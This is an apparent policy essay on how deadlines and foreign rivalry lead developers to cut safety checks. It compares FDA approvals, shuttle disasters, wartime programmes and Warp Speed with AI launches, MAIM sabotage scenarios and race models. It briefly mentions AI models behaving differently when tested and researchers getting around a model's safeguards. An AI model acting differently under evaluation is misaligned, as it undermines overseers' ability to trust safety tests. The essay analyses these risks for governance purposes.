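Other fields allow better comparisons than AI, where nobody can rerun a launch without its deadline to see how much longer the testing would have lasted. Congress gave the US drug regulator deadlines in 1992 and changed one of them five years later, so researchers can compare decisions made close to a deadline with those made at other times. The inquiries into the two space shuttle disasters had access to internal records of the kind that AI companies keep private. Wartime and pandemic programmes add cases in which delay could lead to deaths as well as lost sales.

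### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Before 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. A new law then let the agency charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. In return, the FDA had to review nine in ten applications on time. It had six months for drugs that promised a significant advance and twelve months for the rest. After 1997, the twelve-month limit became ten months. If the FDA missed the target, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

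Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008 that drugs approved just before the FDA's review deadlines later had more safety problems. FDA officials disputed the finding. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) extended the study to a longer period and more measures of safety.

They first showed that deadlines affected the timing of the FDA's decisions. When the limit for ordinary drugs was twelve months, approvals peaked in the twelfth month. After the limit fell to ten months, the approval rate in the tenth month rose about nineteenfold and the rate in the twelfth fell by two thirds. This shift is hard to explain unless the deadline caused the peak.

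Among 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, the odds that the FDA later added its most serious warning to the label were 3.3 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline as for the others. Their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high, and they had about 70% more safety alerts. Odds ratios can make a difference in risk sound larger than it is. If 10% of the other drugs later received the warning, an odds ratio of 3.3 would mean that about 27% of the drugs approved just before a deadline did.

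These estimates are imprecise because few drugs are withdrawn. The paper's standard errors imply a 95% range of roughly 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals and 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings. A more serious problem is that difficult drugs could collect near the deadline even if nobody hurried. Reviewers can approve a simple drug early, while a drug that raises doubts may take all the time available. Carpenter and his co-authors tried to allow for this by comparing drugs that were alike in other respects, but acknowledged that they could not rule out hidden differences.

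Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 analysis left out obvious confounding factors and used data with clear errors. In their corrected data, the link between time limits and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Schick, Miller and colleagues found in a related 2017 study, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, that most easily quantified information from a drug's review did not predict such problems. They suggested that the data reviewers now have might not be enough to avoid these problems. If so, more time would not have helped, though a longer review also allows for discussion and judgement, which are hard to quantify.

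A later study, *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020), avoids part of this dispute by using dates that have no legal force. It found that 18.6% of approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and before the Lunar New Year only in Asia. Holidays are unlikely to affect which drugs are dangerous, so a link between holidays and safety problems is clearer evidence that the cause lies with the reviewers.

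Drugs approved in these rushes had more reports of harm afterwards, including hospitalisations and deaths. The effect was stronger for drugs approved in an especially busy December. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that December drugs were more complex, or that companies had timed their applications to reach the FDA in a lax month. They roughly estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. Reports of harm are an imperfect measure, since popular drugs attract more of them. The study also could not measure how much patients gain from earlier access to drugs that work.

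There is strong evidence that deadlines change when decisions are made and moderate evidence that they make decisions worse. The evidence about which checks suffer is weaker, but it fits the AI record. Two of the last steps in a drug's review are consulting outside advisers and settling the label, which tells doctors about dangers and doses. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of too little time for both, and inspectors described a "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process". Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA was less likely to consult an advisory committee about a drug once it had deadlines. It seemed even less likely to do so for drugs approved just before a deadline, though that result was significant in only one of two models. The FDA had far more staff by then, so more money did not fully protect the last and most public part of the review.

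### What the shuttle schedule removed

NASA wanted to fly the space shuttle up to 24 times a year. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, this effort compressed training, caused a shortage of spare parts and diverted resources to immediate problems. On 28 January 1986, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past the rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal it.

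Several safety checks had been dropped or reduced by then. Until 1983, the offices that managed parts of the shuttle had to report every problem with flight-critical hardware to the managers of the whole programme. NASA then limited this requirement to problems with shared parts and connections. In 1984 and 1985, Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, sent none of its monthly problem reports to those managers. Staff at the launch site had also stopped inspecting the O-rings. NASA's chief engineer oversaw safety across the agency, but only two of his twenty staff worked on shuttle safety and reliability, one for a quarter of their time and the other for a tenth.

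Other checks remained formally in place but had little effect. Since 1982, NASA's official list had classed the joint as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle, but most problem reports still described it as having a backup. After serious O-ring damage on a flight in 1985, Marshall placed a formal launch constraint on the next six flights, which should have stopped them until the problem was resolved. Marshall waived the constraint each time, and managers elsewhere did not hear of it. Nobody invited a safety representative to the teleconference the night before the launch, when engineers from the booster's manufacturer argued against flying in the cold.

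The test of the joint's seals may have made the danger worse. Technicians doubled the air pressure they applied to the joint, and the higher pressure sometimes blew holes in the putty that shielded the O-rings from hot gas. O-ring damage in these joints occurred on one of the first nine flights and on more than half of the next sixteen. The data were available, but nobody in the safety organisation put them together.

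The inquiry has stronger evidence of what lapsed than of the schedule being the reason. The safety director who proposed the 1983 change later explained it as streamlining, because NASA considered the shuttle operational and no longer experimental. The commission thought NASA might have coped with the pressure if it had kept the thorough procedures of the Apollo programme. Apollo also had a deadline and a Soviet rival, so pressure alone did not determine how careful NASA was. But Apollo had much more money, and it had tightened its procedures after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967.

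Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost Columbia in a similar way. In October 2002, a large piece of insulating foam broke off another shuttle's fuel tank. A group that examined the launch images recommended classing this as an anomaly, which NASA would have had to resolve before the next flight. Managers instead asked for a report by 5 December, although the next launch was due on 10 November, and then moved the deadline to after Columbia's planned return. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that managers had come to accept foam loss over many safe landings, much as Rasmussen's account of drift would predict. It also found that the goal of finishing part of the International Space Station on time encouraged them to keep flying. NASA held the readiness review and kept the investigation open, but the findings were not due until after two more launches.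 Foam fatally damaged Columbia during the second.

### The race for an atomic bomb

The US government began its wartime atomic project because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The project worked in secret and had no outside safety regulator, but it kept some expensive precautions.

The Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago set up a health division in 1942. Workers gave regular blood samples and wore film badges that recorded radiation, and the laboratory adopted the pre-war exposure limit of 0.1 roentgen a day. At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, staff swabbed workers' noses to check for plutonium dust. In 1945 doctors lowered the limit for plutonium in a worker's body from five micrograms to one. The project put its large plutonium reactors at Hanford, a remote site in Washington State, after planners judged that its Tennessee site was too close to Knoxville.

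The first reactor was an exception. Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago laboratory, had planned to build it in a forest outside the city, but a labour dispute delayed construction there, so he let Enrico Fermi build it under the stands of a university sports ground. Compton did not ask the university's president, and later wrote that the president could only have refused. Fermi planned the experiment carefully, with very low power and several ways to stop the reaction. It went well in December 1942, but nobody had told the people living nearby about the risk to them.

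The project was least careful with people outside its workforce. Fuel from the Hanford reactors had to cool before chemists could dissolve it to extract the plutonium, partly so that radioactive iodine could decay. The plant shortened this wait to get plutonium sooner. Half of the iodine decays every eight days, so fuel that cools for 40 days instead of 60 contains almost six times as much. Hanford released hundreds of thousands of curies of iodine into the air in its first few years. In July 1945 the army tested a bomb in New Mexico with radiation monitors and evacuation plans in place, but without warning the residents. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, almost all without informed consent, to learn how the body excretes it and use the results to protect the workers.

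This roughly matches the prediction that developers keep safety work that benefits them and cut work that mainly benefits others. An outbreak of radiation sickness among skilled workers would have slowed the project and endangered its secrecy, while illness among farmers downwind years later would not have done either.

Some of the danger at Los Alamos came from working habits that outlasted the wartime race. Physicists there brought plutonium close to a chain reaction by hand. Harry Daghlian received a fatal dose of radiation this way six days after Japan announced its surrender, and Louis Slotin did nine months later.

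### Loading ammunition at Port Chicago

On 17 July 1944, ammunition exploded as sailors loaded a ship at Port Chicago, a naval depot in California, killing 320 people. About two thirds were Black enlisted men, whom the segregated navy had assigned to do the loading.

The navy needed ammunition for the war in the Pacific, and the commander of the Port Chicago depot set a target of ten tons per hatch per hour. Officers posted each division's tonnage, and some bet on the results. The loaders had no formal training in handling explosives, and many of their officers had little. *The Port Chicago Mutiny* (Robert Allen, 1989) reports that a Coast Guard officer whose team supervised the loading objected that it was unsafe, and withdrew the team when the navy would not change its methods. The loading continued without them, just as Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 when Apollo declined to give a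 verdict on it.

Speed may not have caused the explosion. Everyone close enough to see what happened died, and the navy's court of inquiry could not determine the cause. The court cleared the officers. Weeks later, 258 of the surviving loaders refused to resume loading, and the navy convicted fifty of them of mutiny. It exonerated the fifty in 2024.

The case is better evidence about training. People on the pier could read the tonnage but couldn't see how much safer a trained crew would have been. The navy began to train its ammunition loaders after the explosion, even though the war went on for another year, so it could have trained them earlier.

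### Vaccines in under a year

Operation Warp Speed, which the US government announced in May 2020, was at least as urgent. It aimed to supply a Covid-19 vaccine by January 2021, although vaccines had usually taken years to develop. Yet it kept the slowest and most expensive safety check, a trial with tens of thousands of volunteers.

A company normally tests a vaccine on dozens of people, then hundreds, then thousands, and builds up large-scale production only once it expects approval. Warp Speed overlapped these steps. Companies prepared the large trials while the small ones were still running, and manufactured doses before anyone knew whether they worked. If a vaccine failed, the government would throw the doses away. It supported six vaccines based on three technologies. If each had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be 88%. The chances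 were not independent, because all six vaccines targeted the same protein, but supporting several still meant the government did not have to rely on one company or press it to succeed.

The government spent about $18 billion. Pfizer took no money for development, but had an advance order worth almost $2 billion if its vaccine proved successful.

The FDA also set the standard for success in advance, announcing in June 2020 that a vaccine should prevent at least half of cases. In October, despite objections from the White House, it asked for a median of two months of safety data after the last dose, which made authorisation before the November election practically impossible. Two of the large trials each stopped for weeks while independent experts investigated a volunteer's illness. In Pfizer's trial of more than 43,000 people, 162 people in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group caught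 Covid-19, an efficacy of 95%. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December.

Warp Speed did cut the amount of data collected before release to two months, much less than the FDA would normally want before a full licence, and even large trials miss rare harms. Johnson & Johnson gave its vaccine to about 22,000 people in its main trial. In April 2021, American regulators paused its use after monitoring after release turned up six reports of a dangerous type of blood clot among nearly seven million people. At that rate, the trial would have needed to be about fifty times larger to expect a single case. Manufacturing was less careful. Workers contaminated about 15 million doses at a Baltimore factory that the government had paid to prepare for mass production, though inspectors caught the mistake before anyone received them.

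Russia offers a rough comparison from the same pandemic. It approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020 after trials with 76 people, before the large trial had begun. The vaccine later appeared to work well, but the government could not have known that at the time. The FDA itself authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19 in March 2020 on very limited evidence, and revoked the authorisation in June. Neither an emergency nor a respected regulator determines whether a government waits for a large trial before approving a drug or vaccine.

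### Money, an outside judge and an agreed test

| Programme | Money to avoid choosing between speed and safety | Outsider able to stop it | Agreed test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug reviews after 1992 | yes, fees paid for more staff | none over the FDA's own timetable | yes, for whether the drug works |
| Space shuttle | no, short of staff and parts | no | none in use for O-ring damage |
| Atomic project | yes | no | yes for the bomb, no for later illness |
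| Port Chicago | training was affordable | no, the Coast Guard could only object | only for tonnage |
| Operation Warp Speed | yes | yes, the FDA | yes, announced in advance |

The Manhattan Project had enough money to work in parallel, so it built plants for several methods of making bomb material before anyone knew which would work. But money goes to safety only if someone insists on it. Nobody outside the project could insist on protecting the people downwind of Hanford, so the project spent its money on speed.

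An independent regulator helps most when it loses nothing from a delay. The FDA could insist on two months of safety data despite heavy political pressure because it wouldn't lose money if a vaccine came late. With ordinary drugs, the FDA's income depended on meeting deadlines, and the agency itself hurried.

A public standard for success also protects the regulator from pressure. Once the FDA had published its standard, anyone could see if the agency lowered it. The FDA had no such standard for hydroxychloroquine, and it authorized the drug on thin evidence.

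### What carries over to AI

The checks that failed in these cases resemble those that AI developers cut. Outside advice suffered in drug reviews, and the navy ignored it at Port Chicago. NASA kept its reviews but stopped giving decision-makers the information they needed. An AI company could likewise hold every meeting its safety framework requires while giving reviewers too little information, too late. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group was in a similar position with GPT-4o.

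AI developers could also copy some of Warp Speed's methods. They could pay outside evaluators to build their tests on early checkpoints, develop safeguards during training, and keep a second, already tested model ready to launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. These measures cost money, but the largest developers can afford them.

Other parts of the comparison with vaccine development fail. A vaccine dose in a warehouse harms nobody while the trial continues, but staff may already be using a finished AI model before testing ends, and someone could steal it. Working in parallel is therefore safe only if the developer restricts internal deployment until the tests are done. A vaccine maker could also finish second and still have a buyer, because the government had ordered doses from several companies. No buyer protects AI companies in a similar way if a rival launches first.

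AI also lacks an agreed test of whether a model is safe to release. A vaccine trial counts illnesses in two groups, and being observed does not change how the virus behaves. An AI model might behave differently when it is being tested, which is why Apollo drew no firm conclusion from GPT-6 Astra's good behaviour. Even a regulator with full power to stop a release would need a standard for which test results justify stopping it.

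If governments create such a regulator, the drug deadlines suggest that a maximum review time backed by financial penalties could lead to hurried approvals in the final weeks. A minimum wait, like the one Dario Amodei proposed, removes the reward for finishing early, but someone would still need to judge the work done during the wait.

Researchers can't yet study AI launches statistically the way they have studied drug approvals, because the length of outside testing is public for only about a dozen AI releases. Even with exact dates for 337 drugs, researchers could not agree on whether approval deadlines caused harm.

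## How a threat from a foreign state would change the cuts

The pressure on AI developers has so far come mostly from competitors and investors, but a hostile state could threaten to destroy the project itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that if one state comes close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, its rivals will try to disable the project before it succeeds. The rivals would have reason to attack because a state that controlled such a system could dominate them, and losing control of it could endanger everyone.

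The attacks would escalate, starting with spies learning about the project from its staff's phones and messages. Hackers or blackmailed employees might then secretly corrupt the training data or the model's weights. Open cyberattacks on cooling and power systems could follow, with missile strikes on data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes relations between the AI powers, and they want to preserve it because they expect the fear of sabotage to slow everyone down.

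### Whether the target would rush

A threatened project might instead cut safety work to finish sooner. It would do so only if its leaders believed the threat and thought that finishing sooner would make them safer. Cutting safety work would also have to save useful time, and their government would have to prefer speed to caution.

The leaders could easily believe the threat, since Hendrycks and colleagues think one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. But the sabotage that is easiest to get away with is hard to notice, because training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons. Engineers might spend weeks looking for a bug that a foreign agency had planted. A developer that doesn't know it is under attack has no reason to hurry, so sabotage creates time pressure only if the rival announces it or the developer catches an attempt. MAIM does depend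 on announcements, because a threat can't deter developers who don't know about it.

Under MAIM, states strike at projects that look like a bid for dominance, so a developer that races ahead gives them more reason to strike. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that the threat alone could lead countries to police themselves and avoid provocative development. The belief that speed brings safety assumes that the finished system would give its owner a lasting military advantage, in which case finishing sooner would leave a rival less time to attack. But the finished model would still run in the same exposed data centres.

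Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project needs 20 more weeks of training and 4 weeks of testing, and that a rival has a 2% chance of disabling it in any week. The rival then has a 38% chance of succeeding before release. Dropping all the tests lowers that chance to 33%. But if the visible rush raises the weekly chance to 3%, the total rises to 46% even without the tests.

Cutting outside tests would save little time, because outside testers have typically had about five weekdays with a model. A developer could gain more by giving safety research fewer chips, by weakening its monitoring, or by refusing to stop when something goes wrong. Sabotage also makes some tests more valuable, because a developer that suspects tampering has to find out whether its model still behaves as intended.

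A government that feels threatened might well accept the risk of losing control of its AI. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials in an AI race could tolerate a risk of 10% or more if the alternative was falling behind. But those officials would also have to live with a system that disobeyed them. Fear of foreign enemies can also make a government ask for more testing, as it did in Washington in June 2026.

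The weakest step in the argument is that finishing sooner makes the project safer. If the rival can see the project's progress, rushing increases the danger and restraint is better. If the rival can't see it, the target benefits from speed and secrecy, and would probably want both. That combination is the worst case for safety work, because secrecy would also keep out people who might notice the cuts.

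### What the race models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known mathematical model of an AI race. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

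A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The parameter μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking, so a team gains a lot by skimping on safety when μ is small.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so each unit of extra chance is worth se. Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster in that case. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

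se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

This level is the equilibrium, where no team gains by being the only one to change. If μ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety.

For example, with two teams and μ = 0.8, raising enmity from a low 0.5 to the maximum of 1 lowers each team's choice of s from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 60%.

Knowledge changes the result. When a team knows only its own capability x, the two-team equilibrium is s = x/(1 + e), because a team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance. When both teams know both capabilities, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, up to a maximum of 1. Averaging over all possible capabilities gives these chances of disaster:

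| What the two teams know | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 20% | 60% |
| Only their own | 64% | 73% |
| Both capabilities | 49% | 73% |

A threat of sabotage would probably raise enmity, since people expect worse treatment from a winner who has threatened them. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory, as in the slogan "Better dead than Red." Spying would also give the teams more knowledge, moving them down the table, and in this model some knowledge is always more dangerous than none.

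The model doesn't allow either side to attack the other, so it leaves out the possibility that going slowly prevents an attack. It also treats safety as a single number, so it predicts how much safety work teams give up but not which practices they cut first.

Later models by the political scientist Robert Trager and his co-authors give different results about the effect of information. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model states that race to field a dangerous military technology whose failure would harm all of them. An earlier version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explains that when states learn about a rival, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners to win. Trager and his co-authors also found that races are usually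 more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the odds of victory. The 2013 model is an extreme case, because the team with the highest score always wins, however narrowly.

The disagreement matters for MAIM because Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to inspect each other's data centres so that nobody attacks by mistake. Inspections might calm the race if they revealed a wide gap, but could make it more reckless if the gap were narrow. With the best openly available Chinese models only months behind the American ones in late 2026, the narrow gap is the more worrying possibility.

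*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) adds a separate influence, which is how much safety work reduces performance. A developer that can test during training loses less time by being careful, whatever it thinks of its rival. Unlike models such as the 2013 one, *IAEA Solution* (2022) does not assume that the race has a known end. It finds that a leader can sometimes share technology with a laggard in return for restraint, even if neither can verify that the other is complying. Under some conditions, this works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A state that expects to gain from such a deal has less reason to sabotage the leader, and the leader has less reason to rush.

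### DeepSeek and the Pentagon's strategy

There is some evidence of how American companies and officials behave when they see a foreign rival catching up. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that nearly matched OpenAI's best at a much lower price. Sam Altman responded on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Within days OpenAI launched its deep research tool without a system card.

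DeepSeek, however, was a business rival and did not threaten to sabotage anyone. OpenAI reacted to it much as it reacted to Google's gains later that year, so the rival's nationality made no obvious difference. Outside testing did not clearly shrink either, since METR had one more day to test GPT-4.5 that February than it had to test o1-preview before the DeepSeek shock.

The US defence department, now called the Department of War (2026), has been much more explicit about putting speed first. In a strategy dated 9 January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race and argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas in which the department must eliminate "blockers". He also wanted officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", and created a monthly Barrier Removal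 Board that can waive any requirement not set by law.

Hegseth also ordered monthly reports on how quickly the main AI projects put their systems into use, but no equivalent measure of alignment. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that alignment will get less attention as a result. The Decoder reports that the US Navy's AI strategy repeats the trade-off between slowness and alignment.

The strategy mainly concerns how the armed forces adopt AI, not how companies develop it. Developers will already have tested most of the models. But the department is also a customer, so it can push suppliers to move faster. Hegseth made the forces' ability to use a new model within 30 days of its public release a main criterion for future purchases. He also wanted models free of usage rules that might limit lawful military applications. A developer that wanted two extra months to adapt its safeguards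 for military use could lose the contract.

Anthropic's experience suggests that refusing such demands can hurt a company. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which the company called retaliation for its refusal to relax limits on certain military uses. A judge blocked parts of the designation in March 2026, and the government appealed, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

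### When Washington slowed the launches

Five months after Hegseth's memo, security fears led the same government to ask for more testing. Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities Anthropic had announced in April, prompted the change. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up a voluntary scheme for early testing. Developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified test of hacking abilities to decide which models were capable enough to be covered.

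Competition had already shortened the scheme. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft offered the government 90 days. BGR, a lobbying firm, called the reduction to "up to" 30 days a minor win for the technology industry. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) reports that Trump had called off a signing on 21 May because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". The full 30 days would still include about 21 weekdays, enough to meet the four-week standard that most outside testers never reach, but the "up to" wording allows for much less time.

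Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to persuade the company to wait. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

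The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) writes that their findings reportedly made the White House worry about China's access to the technology. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had given no specific details in writing, and added in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same software flaws. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence.

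OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was also delayed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said officials wanted to be sure of the safeguards because the model's abilities were "Mythos-like". On 26 June OpenAI gave access to about 20 partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and continued testing with outside experts. CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the partners got access, according to Quartz (2026).

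Reuters reported in *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6* that Altman accepted the testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". OpenAI argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems.

In both of these cases, fear of a foreign state led to more testing, which is evidence against the claim that such fear always reduces it. But the officials feared that enemies would use an American model, which is a reason to restrict its release. Restricting release would not help if they feared that an enemy would destroy the project first. They could hold a model back from the public and still press the company to train the next one faster. Neither delay required Anthropic or OpenAI to stop training.

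Some critics doubt that the process was a good way to make models safer. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) accepts that the controls on Anthropic may have been legitimate, but warns that a president with secret rules could hold back one company's model and let a favoured competitor release its own. An article in War on the Rocks argues that unpredictable pauses push customers towards Chinese models. If officials come to agree, competition with China will become a reason to shorten the reviews again.

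### What would happen to each practice

External testing would probably be cut most, at least when the testers are foreign. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute before an American review, "because they're American companies". Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) cites a Politico report that the companies did not object and that Anthropic limited the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

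The US government had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The episode still shows how easily a government can interrupt outside testing. Britain is a close ally and UK AISI had tested many American models, but the institute has no legal power to demand access and depends on the companies' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). If the US government feared sabotage, it would have a stronger reason to keep models away from foreign testers and from small non-profits that a spy could infiltrate.

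Government testers might replace outside testers such as METR and Apollo. The NSA's deputy director wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Intelligence agencies can protect secrets and may get more time to test than METR or Apollo. But they have their own uses for a model that is good at hacking, so they are less independent judges of whether it should exist. Under MAIM, rival states could also become outside inspectors, because the threat of attack gives them leverage to demand access to data centres.

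**Documentation** is easy to cut in the name of security, since a detailed system card could help an enemy. The American testing scheme is already secret. Officials finalised its rules in August 2026 but had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The rules were still unpublished on 13 October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, adds that outsiders could not tell which models they covered or whether they prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that decisions about access are moving from open politics into national security. State laws like SB 53 still require public reports, so developers would probably publish shorter ones before they stopped altogether.

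**Safety staff** could lose access to the models they study. The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, whatever their jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a large share of the top researchers in an American superintelligence project would be Chinese nationals, and that saboteurs would try to recruit or blackmail insiders. A threatened developer would have good reason to vet its employees, limit what each can see and treat leaks as a danger to the country. These measures would also make it harder for a worried tester to warn the public. A resignation letter like David Robinson's might be illegal if it described classified work.

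**Pause commitments** would be the easiest to abandon, because some already depend on what rivals do. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay require evidence about its rivals, which would be hard to get about a secret military project. OpenAI's commitment would be stronger, because its exception applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system, and a hostile army may never release one. OpenAI could still rewrite the exception. The strongest counterargument is that a credible threat of sabotage might force a pause that no company would accept alone.

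**Internal testing** would shift in focus more than it would shrink. Developers would test more for tampering and for hacking ability, which is also what the American scheme measures. Tests of whether the model might help the public misuse biology would matter less if only the government could use it. Alignment tests are the most likely to be cut, because they are slow, their results are hard to interpret, and Hegseth has already told his department to accept imperfect alignment. Yet these tests matter most for a secret model that staff use to speed up their own research.

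Security work would grow, as the theory predicts for safeguards that also protect the product, but it can't remove the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that moving data centres underground could make construction take three to five times as long and raise total costs to several hundred billion dollars, while still leaving the project open to hackers and disloyal staff. Security also needs skilled people. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards by moving them from other teams. It did not disclose which teams they came from. If a sabotage threat led to a similar move and the people came from alignment research, the developer would be better protected against attack but less able to tell whether its model was safe.

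### How large the effect would be

Nobody can yet estimate how much safety work a sabotage threat would remove, because no developer is known to have tested and released a frontier model under one. In the race models, greater enmity increases risk, but enmity has no unit. In the illustration, raising it from 0.5 to 1 triples the risk, but that step doesn't correspond to any measured change in relations between the United States and China. The only real delays with known lengths, 19 and 13 days, led to more testing, and in both cases officials feared misuse.

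Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, as the precedent for covert sabotage. If an AI developer discovered similar sabotage, its response would provide the first direct evidence of how a foreign threat changes which safety practices get cut. Researchers could compare its testing windows, staff numbers and use of computing power before and after the discovery, if the developer were still allowed to publish them.
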